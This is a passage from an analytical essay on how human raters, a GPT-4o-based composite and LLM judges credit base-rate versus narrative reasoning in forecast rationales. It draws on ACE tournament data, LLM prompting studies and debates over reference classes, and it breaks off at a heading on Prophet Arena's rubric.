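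The regression may also understate how much base rates help, because some of the faults they prevent are scored separately. If looking up a base rate stops someone from declaring an outcome certain, part of the benefit appears as a lower score on Extreme Confidence. The weight on Statistical Reasoning then reflects only the benefit that remains among equally confident people.

Neither base rates nor Inside View has any weight at the level of single forecasts, so overlap between the two can't explain why base rates have none. A low Inside View score also doesn't prove that a rationale makes a reference-class argument, since a rationale can mention precedent without deriving a rate from it.

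This standard is easy to meet when comparing weights. A grader that gives no separate bonus for Statistical Reasoning, but marks down rationales that ignore precedent, could be weighting both about right. In a matched rewrite test, however, replacing a narrative argument with a base-rate argument changes both patterns at once, so the relevant credit is their combined weight. At forecaster level, that is 0.028 for a change of one standard deviation in each, or about three-fifths of the weight on Forecast and Rationale Align. For single forecasts, it is only 0.001.

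### Weak forecasts and new questions

The composite identifies bad forecasts better than it identifies the best ones. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues sorted the rationales by grade into nine equal groups and measured each group's average accuracy relative to the crowd. Accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third lowest, but by only 0.01 within the middle three groups and 0.02 within the top three. For forecasters, the corresponding gains were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, so the grades remained somewhat informative in the higher groups.

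They also tried using the grades to improve a crowd forecast. For each question, they took the first thirty forecasts, kept the ten or twenty with the highest grades, and combined those. Ranking by the forecaster-level composite helped, but ranking by the grade of the individual rationale did little, especially when they combined the forecasts by taking the median, which already limits the influence of outliers. By the same logic, a grader might be most useful for catching rationales that ignore history altogether, and add little by ranking careful base-rate arguments against each other.

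The ACE events took place long before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could have recognised how some of them turned out. To guard against this, the researchers applied the ACE weights unchanged to a newer experiment, Team Dynamics, whose 24 questions resolved in summer 2025. Its participants gave three numbers for each quantity instead of a probability. They judged, for example, that the outcome had a 25 percent chance of falling below the first number, 50 percent below the second and 75 percent below the third. The error for each number q, with outcome x and stated chance α, was

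α × (x − q) if the outcome was above q, and (1 − α) × (q − x) if it was below.

The researchers averaged the three errors and ranked people within each question. The composite correlated with accuracy at .16 across 42,809 rationales and at .46 across 2,221 forecasters. These correlations are only slightly lower than the ACE figures, even though the questions, people and type of forecast were different. This makes it hard to attribute the original result to memorised outcomes. However, the test covers the composite as a whole, so it doesn't establish that the result for base rates in particular carried over.

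### What happened when people learned to use base rates

Random assignment to training might show whether base rates make people more accurate, which correlations can't. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared trained and untrained newcomers on accuracy as well as pattern scores, and found almost no difference in accuracy. The trained group averaged −0.12 and the untrained group −0.13, a gap of 0.01 standard deviations (p = .89). The trained newcomers looked more accurate in season 2, at −0.07 against −0.46, but that difference wasn't significant (p = .15) and nearly disappeared in the next two seasons.

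This is compatible with the 6 to 11 percent improvement that Chang and colleagues found. With only about 200 people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.18 to 0.20 standard deviations. A true gain of 0.09, the size of the training effect in the earlier regression over all four years, would usually go undetected in a sample this small. The analysis also covers only newcomers who wrote rationales, so if training changed who wrote them, the two groups were no longer strictly comparable.

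Even a clear gain in accuracy wouldn't have shown that teaching base rates caused it, because the same lessons also covered averaging several estimates, extrapolating trends and avoiding overconfidence. It remains unclear whether the extra statistical arguments improved anyone's forecasts, and the researchers recommend a new experiment to find out.

### Prompting LLMs to use base rates

Researchers can ask an LLM the same questions again with different instructions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave twelve models 334 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, along with summaries of news articles. One prompt told the model to look for comparison classes, start from a base rate and adjust it for the latest news. The other asked for a film script in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock look back on the event.

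Eleven of the twelve models did worse with the script than with the direct prompt. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3, the best model with the direct prompt, rose from 0.1352 to 0.1985 (lower is better). On another 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news as each question opened, ten of the twelve models did worse with the script, and o3's score rose from 0.1375 to 0.1544.

The prompts differed in too many other ways for this result to show that narrative analysis is less accurate. The script had to be under 150 words, while the direct prompt called for a careful list of arguments on both sides. The script's forecasters were never wrong, and the model had to choose a probability that matched what had "happened". Lu wanted to know whether fiction could draw out knowledge that a model wouldn't otherwise use, and the experiment was enough to answer that. In a fair test of narrative analysis,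 the model would write a serious account of actors and motives, at the same length as the base-rate version.

One of o3's answers to the direct prompt also shows how a base-rate argument can go wrong. The question, which opened on 17 September 2024, was whether the US Department of Agriculture would close a recall of liquid egg products before 1 October. The recall began on 30 June. According to o3, 85 percent of similar recalls closed within three months, and 75 percent within about 80 days. It started from 85 percent, subtracted 10 points for possible delays and general uncertainty, added 5 because the recall was small and simple, and forecast 80 percent. The recall closed in time.

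The answer gave no source for either percentage, and the 85 percent was the wrong starting point. By 17 September, the recall was 79 days old. If it was still open, as the question implies, it belonged to the 25 percent of recalls that take longer than 80 days. By o3's figures, only 10 of every 25 such recalls would close by the three-month mark, a chance of about 40 percent. Since the event happened, the forecast of 80 percent got a Brier score of 0.04, while the better-reasoned 40 percent would have got a worse score of 0.36.

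Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, made much smaller changes to the instructions. They put 100 yes-or-no questions to four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a plain control prompt and 37 variations on it. In Base Rate First, the model had to start from how often similar events had happened and adjust that figure for the present case. The group of prompts built on reference cases also included Frequency-Based Reasoning.

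In the main analysis, Frequency-Based Reasoning lowered the average Brier score by 0.014 and Base Rate First lowered it by 0.011. The models' average scores were about 0.21 to 0.23, so these are improvements of 5 or 6 percent, close to the low end of the improvement people got from training. But neither result was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 37 prompts.

The published p-values make the evidence look weaker than it was. Based on the test statistics, the uncorrected values should be about .01 for Frequency-Based Reasoning and .04 for Base Rate First. A standard correction for 37 comparisons raises them to .13 and .25, which the paper lists as unadjusted. Applying the same correction again would give .77 for both prompts, which matches the paper's "adjusted" value. Both results are non-significant after one correction, so the main conclusion stands.

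In a simpler analysis, both prompts beat the control even after correction, with gains of 0.019 and 0.016. The abstract's statement that base rates bring "slight benefits" is based on this result. The simpler test treats nearly 400 forecasts per prompt as independent, although they come from four models answering the same 100 questions. A question that suits a prompt will probably suit it in several models, so there is less independent evidence than the test assumes.

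Any real gain may also have had little to do with reference classes. Prompting a model to reason step by step, with no mention of base rates, improved the score by 0.011, the same as Base Rate First. The two base-rate prompts also produced the lowest average forecasts of the 38 prompts, just under 43 percent compared with 45 percent for the control. If most of the questions resolved "no", any prompt that lowered the forecasts would have tended to improve the score. A prompt for several reference classes improved it by only 0.004, and a prompt for Bayesian reasoning, a formal way to update a probability on new evidence, worsened it by 0.030.

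Schoenegger and colleagues then combined the more promising prompts and added two models trained to reason before answering, OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini. None of the combinations significantly beat the control. Base Rate First and Frequency-Based Reasoning together gained 0.004, and Base Rate First with step-by-step reasoning made no measurable difference.

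## When a reference class deserves little weight

OpenAI's o3 based its forecast for the egg recall on the record of all similar recalls, although this one had already outlasted most of them. A grader would have been right to mark that rationale down, even though the forecast scored well. Forecasters who ignore precedent are less accurate on average, but not every base rate is a good one.

### One case, several classes

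Any event belongs to many classes, and their rates can differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this difficulty the problem of the reference class. John Venn had raised it in the nineteenth century with the case of a fifty-year-old Englishman who has consumption. Statistics on fifty-year-old Englishmen give him a very different chance of reaching sixty-one than statistics on consumptives do.

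The philosopher Renée Bolinger gives a version of a puzzle about legal evidence in which a thousand people attend a rodeo and only ten of them pay. Alfred is the only Canadian former boy scout in the crowd. What is the chance that he paid?

| Reference class | Paid | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at the rodeo | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Former boy scouts | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Canadians | 2 of 3 | 67% |

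All three counts are correct, and Alfred belongs to all three classes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rules out the 1 percent, but it doesn't clearly settle whether to use scouts or Canadians, since neither group contains the other and Alfred is the only Canadian scout.

The three counts together settle the question. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so one payer must be both a scout and a Canadian, and that can only be Alfred. If one more person had paid, the counts would no longer show whether Alfred did. Forecasters seldom have counts that fit together this well, but they need to look at more than one class to notice when they do.

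Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as an objection to defining probability as frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, finds versions of it in the main rival accounts, including some that define probability as degree of belief. His argument implies that narrative analysis faces the problem too, even though it starts from the case itself. A forecaster who gives a launch a 30 percent chance because Kim Jong Un feels ignored has also picked out some facts about the case and left out others. So the fact that another class could have been chosen is not enough reason to prefer a story to a base rate.

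### How far case evidence should move a base rate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the adjustment, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Suppose, to take invented figures, that launches came in 5 percent of the quarters of Kim's rule, a base rate equivalent to odds of 1 to 19, and that a forecaster knows how often various signs appeared in quarters with and without a launch.

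| Evidence | Quarters with a launch | Quarters without | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim likes attention | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| A hostile speech | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 7% |
| A warning to ships to avoid an area | 50% | 2% | 25 | 57% |
| A missile being fuelled on its launcher | 40% | 0.1% | 400 | 95% |

Kim's liking for attention is a lasting trait, so he had it in the quiet quarters too. Mentioning it should leave the forecast at 5 percent, however well the sentence is written. Evidence that he feels unusually ignored this quarter could justify changing the forecast, because that feeling varies from quarter to quarter.

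When the likelihood ratio is much larger than the odds against the event, here 19 to 1, the evidence far outweighs the base rate, and the choice of reference class matters much less. Suppose two reasonable classes give base rates of 2 and 14 percent. After a hostile speech, the forecasts are 3 and 20 percent. After a sighting of a fuelled missile, they are 89 and 98 percent. A grader who gives little credit for the base rate in the missile case is therefore not making a serious mistake.

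Narratives often combine several clues, but their likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each clue adds something new. Three independent clues with a ratio of 3 each would raise a probability of 5 percent to 59 percent. If a speech, a recalled ambassador and an angry editorial all stem from the same quarrel, a detailed narrative can easily count the same evidence three times. Together they may be worth little more than one clue, which would raise the probability from 5 percent to 14 percent.

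A forecaster commenting on *Multitudinous outside views*, a 2020 post by the superforecaster David Manheim, describes a dispute over such an adjustment. The question was whether Ghislaine Maxwell, the jailed associate of Jeffrey Epstein, would be alive on 1 January 2021. The other party started from the 0.3 percent death rate for 58-year-old American women and objected that going to 10 percent meant an implausible 33-fold increase in the log-odds. (33 is actually the ratio of the two probabilities, and the odds rise about 37-fold.) The commenter replied that actuarial tables were a poor starting point because natural death was not the main risk to her.

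These positions differ less than they seem to, because moving from a broad class to a narrower one is a Bayesian update in which the evidence is whatever defines the narrower class. Both depend on whether being in Maxwell's position is 37 times as common among women who die in the period as among those who survive it. She was alive on the date, which was the likely outcome under both figures.

### When no class fits well

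Some events have no close precedents. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a spectrum of how well past events predict new ones. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate for car accidents might vary by 20 percent with the choice of data, which is good enough for business. Geopolitical events are harder to match to a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who suggested that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. They put human extinction caused by AI at the far end of the spectrum, where no reference class is useful.

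Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to find reference classes for it anyway. Three of them give very different estimates:

| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Species driven extinct after a more capable species arrived | 6.69% | 0 to 67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 0.61 to 6.33% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0 to 0.056% |

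The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. The overall estimate for extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one combines the classes.

Counting past cases also contributes little to the estimate for inventions. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the raw rate is zero. Freitas-Groff instead used 0.5 / (n + 1), a correction similar to Laplace's, where n is the number of threatening inventions. The top of the range corresponds to a list of about 7 such inventions, and the bottom to a list of about 80. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on which inventions someone decides to call threatening. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and encourages readers to adjust the results.

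Lack of precedent doesn't always rule out a reliable estimate. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts using known physics. The post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that asteroid data can overwhelm whatever estimate a person started with, while people who start from different pictures of AI have no comparable data to bring them into agreement.

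Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism doesn't favour narrative analysis either. They find no theory good enough to derive the probability of extinction from, and they call subjective estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They object to using these numbers in public policy, where governments owe citizens a justification, but they don't object to academic forecasting. If they are right, a grader should give little credit to a precise probability of extinction from AI, whichever style of reasoning produced it.

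### The dispute over "the outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argues in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) that people use the phrase “outside view” to make weak arguments seem more respectable than they are. He lists methods he remembers people calling by that name across hundreds of conversations, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, intuitive correction for a suspected bias, and doubt about anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. The research in favour of the outside view was mostly about reference classes, so it lends little support to the other methods.

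Kokotajlo is enthusiastic about reference classes but thinks each of these methods has its place. He wants people to name the method they are using, so that others can ask which class they chose and why. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, responded with a stricter rule, under which an argument is only an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. By that rule, comparing AI with an invasive species is probably an analogy. Another commenter objected that even predicting next year from the last ten years assumes that next year will be similar, so analogies and reference-class arguments differ only in degree.

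Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, replied that he had seen this confusion less often, and that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would solve much of it. He thought most of the listed methods do have something real in common, because they don't rely on a causal model of the thing being forecast. People are often bad at causal reasoning about complex social events, so a crude statistical argument may still do better. Tournament forecasters also have to choose among many possible classes, and they manage well enough. Garfinkel suspected that people are consistently biased towards causal arguments because these are more satisfying to make and let them show off what they know.

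Garfinkel's example was the claim that AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect, around the time computers reached an insect's computing power. If so, human-level AI might arrive when computers reach human-level computing power. Garfinkel pointed out that Nick Bostrom had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s, and that the roboticist Hans Moravec had described the machines of his own day in similar terms. The reference class was "smart people who look at an AI system and see an insect", and their record was poor. When another researcher suggested that Bostrom's remark was little more than a quip, Garfinkel accepted that the old cases would count for less as careful comparisons with real insects appeared. He thought that some people in the effective altruism community relied too much on outside views and others too little, and he wasn't sure which was the bigger problem.

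Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, argues that superforecasters' opinions on AI risk should hardly change anyone's mind. They have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and their skill in geopolitics doesn't seem to carry over to AI. The arguments he has heard from them tend to be of the form "extinction from new technology is rare", and he thinks good arguments about what superintelligent AI would be like defeat these.

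One critic called this circular, since Larsen was using his own view of AI to dismiss people who disagreed with it. Larsen replied that he wasn't rejecting base rates. He thought "the action is mostly in selecting the right base rate", and that AI is more like a new species than an ordinary technology. He granted that he was relying on his own judgment, but said it is legitimate to decide whether to trust people by judging whether their arguments are correct.

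This answer doesn't address the critic's other replies. Forecasting AI risk requires understanding regulation and how technologies spread, as well as the technology itself, and nobody has a proven record in all three. People who were right about benchmarks may be no more likely to be right about extinction than people who were right about elections. AI researchers in a close-knit community can also share blind spots.

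Freitas-Groff's figures partly support Larsen. Choosing the species class over the class of other extinction risks has about the same effect as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,300, so most of the disagreement could come from that choice. But the species class doesn't settle the answer, because its estimates run from 0 to 67 percent, and their average falls from 6.69 to 0.52 percent if the mean is geometric instead of arithmetic. A commenter on *are extreme probabilities for p doom epistemically justifed* suggests that people worried about AI list the possible base rates and argue for the most relevant ones, so that both sides can dispute them line by line.

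### What a competent grader would check

Both sides of this dispute could accept the same five checks on a reference-class argument.

| Check | What a good rationale contains | A fault that should lower the grade |
|---|---|---|
| The class is stated | Which cases count, and over what period | "Historically, this rarely happens" |
| The count is true | Figures that match the record | "3 of 20" when the record shows 9 of 20 |
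| The cases are relevant | A class that fits what is known about the present case | Using all recalls for one that is already 79 days old |
| Rival classes are considered | At least one other reasonable class and its rate | Giving only the class with the most convenient answer |
| The adjustment is justified | Evidence strong enough for the size of the change | Going from 5 to 40 percent because a leader likes attention |

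A grader should penalize a fault according to how much it could change the forecast. Leaving out a competing reference class matters little if the two rates are 4 and 6 percent, but a great deal if they are 1 and 90 percent. When the rates differ, *Model Combination and Adjustment* recommends using several classes and weighting them by relevance. Manheim doubts that weighting is enough, because a forecaster needs some model of the subject to know which cases are comparable.

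His favourite example also shows why the checks shouldn't require a count in every rationale. To forecast asset prices, some superforecasters built models from historical data, while Manheim derived probabilities from option prices, which already reflect what traders know. He recalls getting far better Brier scores on those questions, but a grader that required past frequencies would have rated his method lower.

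A grader's developers can also use outcomes to test its judgments about relevance. Suppose that on 200 separate questions, a broad class gives a probability of about 10 percent and a narrow class gives about 30 percent. If the events happen 28 percent of the time, the narrow class was the better guide for questions of that kind. Developers can't test judgments about human extinction this way, because there is no such record of outcomes.

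Lowering a grade for one of these faults is justified discounting, but a grader that also marks down sound base-rate arguments is under-rewarding them. To distinguish the two, a matched rewrite test needs a third version of the text, with a fault planted in the base-rate argument. Suppose two graders each give the narrative version 6 out of 10. The first gives the sound base-rate version 8 and the faulty version 4, so it is responding to the fault. The second gives both base-rate versions 5. The sound version has no fault to explain its low grade, so the second grader is under-rewarding it if sound base-rate arguments predict accuracy better than narratives do on such questions.

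Graders have to check the narrative as strictly as they check the reference class. A grader might correctly point out that a rationale ignored a rival reference class, then give full marks to a story that ignored every rival explanation. The objection to the base rate would be sound, but the comparison would still be unfair. Graders may also find fault with a class mainly because they dislike the forecast it leads to.

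## What human raters reward in a forecast's explanation

Developers usually train reward models on human preferences and test LLM judges by how often they agree with human raters. If raters give base rates too little credit, a grader that copies them well will do the same and still pass the test.

To find out whether people do, researchers need a large set of rationales with both ratings and known outcomes. The best one comes from the last season of the ACE tournament, in 2014 and 2015.

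### Ratings of 5,190 rationales

During that season, the organisers showed selected rationales as "tips" to forecasters on a separate platform, without the probabilities that went with them. These forecasters had taken the CHAMPS KNOW course and already made their own forecasts on the same questions. They rated each tip on a five-point scale, from "Not at all useful (No use of CHAMPS KNOW)" to "Extremely Useful (Great Integration of CHAMPS KNOW)". Comparison classes are the first item on the CHAMPS KNOW checklist, so these raters had more reason than most people to reward base rates.

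Karvetski, Huang and colleagues kept rationales with at least ten words and at least three ratings, all from yes-or-no questions. That left 58,104 ratings of 5,190 rationales. They compared the average ratings with the EQM composite, using weights fitted to the three earlier seasons.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average human rating | .07 | .40 |
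| EQM composite | .23 | .50 |

The gap for single forecasts is highly significant. The gap for forecasters is based on only 141 people and is not significant (p = .097), though it becomes significant when the researchers include people with as few as five rated rationales.

The ratings helped somewhat in weeding out bad forecasts, but a rationale rated excellent was no more likely to accompany an accurate forecast than one rated fairly good. When the researchers sorted the rationales into nine equal groups by rating, average accuracy relative to the crowd rose from −0.10 in the lowest group to −0.05 in the third. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the middle three groups or among the top three.

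The comparison isn't quite fair to the raters. GPT-4o saw each forecast's probability and the raters didn't. A grader needs the probability to judge Forecast and Rationale Align, the pattern with the most weight in the composite for single forecasts. The researchers also fitted the composite to accuracy, whereas the organisers asked the raters about usefulness. Hiding the probability may have hurt reference-class arguments in particular. "This has happened in 2 of the last 40 quarters" leads up to a probability and looks unfinished without one, while a story about Kim Jong Un's motives reads much the same either way.

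Some of the forecasters also had a reason to please the raters. In the experiment on rewarding good form, these ratings made up half of their form score. Forecasters who try to look careful may succeed without forecasting any better, which would weaken the link between ratings and accuracy.

Individual raters disagreed a good deal. Among pairs who had rated at least 100 of the same tips, the average correlation was only .33. But averaging removes much of this noise. If k raters' scores correlate with each other at r, the reliability of their average is

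k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

which comes to .84 for eleven raters, about the average number per tip. Perfectly reliable ratings would then have correlated with accuracy at about .08 instead of .07, so disagreement explains almost none of the weakness. What averaging can't remove is a preference that the raters share.

### Length, facts and news

The raters shared a strong preference for longer tips. The square root of a tip's word count correlated at .62 with its average rating, but at −.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. Only the Fact Based pattern, which covers verifiable details, predicted the ratings better, at .64.

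Using the EQM patterns and length, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues could predict the ratings at .74, far better than anyone has predicted accuracy from a single rationale. They used LASSO, the same penalised regression as for accuracy. The average tip got 2.79 points out of 5. Being one standard deviation above average added 0.179 points for length, 0.133 for factual writing and 0.083 for easily found news or data, so a tip that far above average on all three would get 3.18. The same increase in Best Practices, the pattern that covers past trends and precedents, added only 0.022.

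The tips the organisers selected averaged 133 words, against 60 for all the rationales in the main analysis, but the forecasts behind them were slightly less accurate relative to the crowd (−0.06 against −0.04). The raters may have favoured longer tips because covering a ten-item checklist takes space and because length can be a sign of effort.

Raters tended to favor concrete reasoning and attention to timing, which also went with better forecasts, and to mark down vague generalities, which went with worse ones. Across all the features, the simple correlations with ratings and with accuracy agreed fairly well, at .45, but the agreement fell to .06 when the researchers compared relative weights instead. Raters gave too much weight to length and facts. They also largely ignored Extreme Confidence, which had the largest weight of any feature in the regression on accuracy, a negative one.

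### Credit for base rates

Statistical Reasoning has no weight in the LASSO model of the ratings, even though raters were told, as part of the scale, to look for comparison classes. This is much weaker evidence of under-reward when compared with the models of accuracy than when taken alone. The table gives each pattern's share of the total weight in its model, with a minus sign where more of the pattern goes with a lower rating or worse accuracy. Length, which isn't shown, has 31 percent of the weight in the model of the ratings.

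| Pattern | Ratings | Accuracy, single forecasts | Accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact Based | 23% | 0 | 0 |
| News or Data Easily Accessible | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Forecast and Rationale Align | 5% | 22% | 15% |
| Best Practices | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Statistical Reasoning | 0 | 1% | under 1% |
| Causal Reasoning | 0 | −3% | −3% |
| Inside View | 0 | 0 | −9% |
| Extreme Confidence | 0 | −18% | 0 |

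Statistical Reasoning has almost no separate weight in the models of accuracy, so raters were hardly wrong to give it none. Inside View is more likely to be a factor they misjudged. Forecasters who ignored precedent did worse on average, but raters didn't mark them down for it, at least after the model accounted for length and facts.

Replacing a narrative argument with a base-rate argument should raise Statistical Reasoning and Best Practices and lower Inside View. The combined credit for these changes is about 4 percent of the total weight in the ratings. The corresponding figure in the model of single forecasts is 1 percent, so by that standard the raters gave base rates slightly too much credit. In the model of forecasters it is 9 percent, which means the raters gave base rates less than half the credit they were due by that standard.

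Neither standard is obviously right. Someone deciding whether to trust a single forecast needs the first. A developer training a model to make thousands of forecasts cares about its average accuracy, which is closer to the second. But the forecaster figures also reflect how diligent people are in general. The shares are rough too, because the 1 percent comes from a weight of 0.001, the smallest the researchers print, and they fitted the accuracy models to a much larger set of rationales.

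Raters may also have rewarded base rates through the Fact Based pattern, whose definition includes "measurable data or outcomes" and "historical facts or timelines". A rationale that counts past launches and gives their dates could score well on that pattern, which would leave Statistical Reasoning with little weight of its own even if raters liked base-rate rationales. A pattern's weight also doesn't always reflect what raters noticed. Raters couldn't see the forecast, yet Forecast and Rationale Align has a positive weight in their ratings, presumably because tips that fit their forecasts were also clearer.

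### Whether the tips helped their readers

A good tip might help readers even if its writer made a poor forecast, for example by pointing out a news story that others had missed. This could be tested because readers could revise their own forecasts after rating a tip. Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, compared the ratings of 8,498 tips from the same tournament with two other measures. Influence was the rate at which readers changed their forecasts after reading a tip, and benefit was whether those changes improved or worsened their accuracy.

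Readers tended to give higher ratings to tips that changed their minds, whether or not the change was an improvement. Ratings correlated with influence at .45 but with benefit at only .01. Longer tips also tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of .59), though length had almost no correlation with benefit (.02).

The measure of benefit is very noisy, since for many tips it depends on one reader's change of mind on one question, and noise pushes correlations towards zero. But Schwartz and colleagues trained a model on the words, grammar and concepts in the tips, and its predictions correlated with benefit at .21 when tested on 500 tips that had each led to more than three changes. The text therefore contained some information about which tips would help, but the ratings didn't reflect it.

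After controlling for length, the researchers looked for language that distinguished high ratings from real benefit. Explanations that contained words such as "article" and "news", quotation marks, numbers or past-tense verbs tended to get higher ratings than their benefit justified. This is weak evidence against the theory that people undervalue base rates, because a count of past cases would probably contain numbers and past-tense verbs. The evidence is weak because a news report about one event also contains many of both, and some of the numbers associated with influence were only list numbering.

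The tips that helped used more words such as "no" and "unlikely", and more conjunctions such as "though" and "whereas". If most of the questions resolved "no", a tip that called the event unlikely would usually have moved readers in the right direction, so they would have benefited from the low base rate even if no tip mentioned it.

### Helpfulness in a newer experiment

The ACE findings all come from one tournament and one checklist. The Team Dynamics experiment, whose questions resolved in 2025, had different findings. Its participants rated from 1 to 5 how helpful other people's rationales were for updating their own forecasts, with no mention of CHAMPS KNOW. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues compared the ratings with accuracy for 42,809 rationales.

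| Measure | Correlation with accuracy, single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy, forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Average helpfulness rating | .19 | .33 |
| EQM composite | .16 | .46 |

For single forecasts, the human raters did slightly but significantly better than the composite. Their ratings also separated good forecasts from very good ones, which the ratings in ACE had not done. The composite was at a disadvantage because the researchers applied the ACE weights unchanged, but that can't explain why the correlation for human ratings was so much higher than the .07 in ACE.

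Different tastes probably don't explain why the raters' preferences went with better forecasts in one study and hardly did so in the other either, since the preferences were much the same in both. The best single predictors of the ratings were again length and Fact Based, though length now came first (.53 against .43). A model trained on the ACE ratings predicted the new ones at .54. Nobody had asked these raters to look for ten separate items, so the checklist can't be the main reason people favour long rationales.

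The type of question may be part of the reason. Team Dynamics participants forecast quantities, such as a figure's value on a certain date, and a rationale with plenty of data might well come with a better estimate. Luck probably mattered less too, since a numerical forecast can be close without being exactly right. Whatever the cause, a finding that raters misjudge some feature of reasoning on one set of questions may not hold on another.

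### Confident advisers

Psychologists have studied how people choose between advisers in simpler experiments, where the advisers are often fictional and the researchers control what they say. One well-known result is the confidence heuristic, a tendency to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004) tested it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*. In three experiments, college students evaluated two financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. One gave moderate probabilities that roughly matched how often the stocks rose, and the other was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the later experiments showed that confidence affected how knowledgeable an adviser seemed.

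The preference can lead raters to favor the worse forecaster. Suppose 70 percent of the stocks rise. An adviser who says 70 percent for each of them gets an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who says 95 percent gets a worse score of 0.27.

A rater who uses the confidence heuristic, treating confidence as a sign of accuracy, would undervalue a base rate of 30 percent next to a story that makes the event sound certain. For a rare event, the heuristic can favour the base rate instead, because the base-rate argument may lead to a forecast of 2 percent while the narrative leads to a cautious 30. The heuristic favours whichever argument makes the stronger claim, and that depends on the question.

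Later experiments suggest that people dislike uncertainty less than the students' choices imply. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, reports eleven studies with 4,806 participants. Participants forecast an uncertain event after receiving advice, then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They marked down advisers who said they were "not sure", but not advice that gave a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or that called one event "more likely" than another.

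Chicago Booth's summary *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants even rated the uncertain advice more highly in some of the comparisons. When they had to choose, most preferred the adviser who included uncertainty. The exception was a confident-seeming adviser who added "probably". In further studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) put confidence intervals around an adviser's estimates. In all but one, participants were more likely to choose the adviser's forecast over their own when it came with an interval, though the difference wasn't always significant.

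Given these results, reference-class arguments should do fairly well with human raters. "It has happened in 2 of the last 40 quarters, so I say 5 percent" confidently states an uncertain forecast. A forecaster who writes "I'm not sure, but history suggests it's unlikely" uses the same kind of evidence but may get a lower mark for sounding unsure. The ACE raters, however, seem to have neither rewarded nor punished extreme confidence.

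### Statistics and anecdotes

Research on persuasion bears more directly on the choice between a base rate and a story, because many experiments compare the effects of statistics with those of an individual's experience. The results are mixed. *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* (2015), a meta-analysis motivated by health campaigns, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more, while narratives influenced intentions more. Rating an argument is closer to forming a belief than to planning an action, so this result suggests that raters should favor statistics.

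In their meta-analysis *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025) found that narratives significantly raised people's perception of risk and their intention to act. Statistics affected attitudes only under some conditions, and had more effect when the message framed them locally. When the event is a disaster, perceived risk is close to what a forecaster estimates, so narratives would have the advantage. But raising perceived risk makes estimates more accurate only if people were underestimating the risk, and a vivid account of a rare event may well move a forecaster further from the truth.

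Some of the disagreement may come from how much the audience cares. Anecdotes tend to do better when the subject is emotionally engaging, such as a serious threat to the reader's own health, and statistics tend to do better when it isn't. Most forecasting questions, such as whether a foreign ministry will hold a summit by March, are unlikely to upset raters in an online tournament. Questions about a pandemic or a war close to home might, so raters' preference for anecdotes could be stronger in a training set with many such questions.

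These experiments differ from forecast grading in three ways. Their narratives usually describe one person's experience, such as a patient's illness, which is weak evidence about anyone else, whereas a narrative analysis of North Korea is about the case being forecast, and its account of Kim's motives might be right. Campaigners choose statistics to support a message, while a base rate is supposed to determine the forecast. Persuasion researchers also measure how much a message changes people's views, which, as the tips in ACE showed, can have little to do with whether those views become more accurate.

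## How LLM judges grade whole forecasts

An LLM judge can grade a rationale much as the ACE raters did, without using a regression to set the weights. Prophet Arena, a benchmark on which language models forecast live questions from the prediction market Kalshi, has one of the few LLM judges with a published rubric. The rubric does not contain the term "base rate", but some of its wording would raise the grade of a base-rate argument and some would lower it.

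### Prophet Arena's rubric

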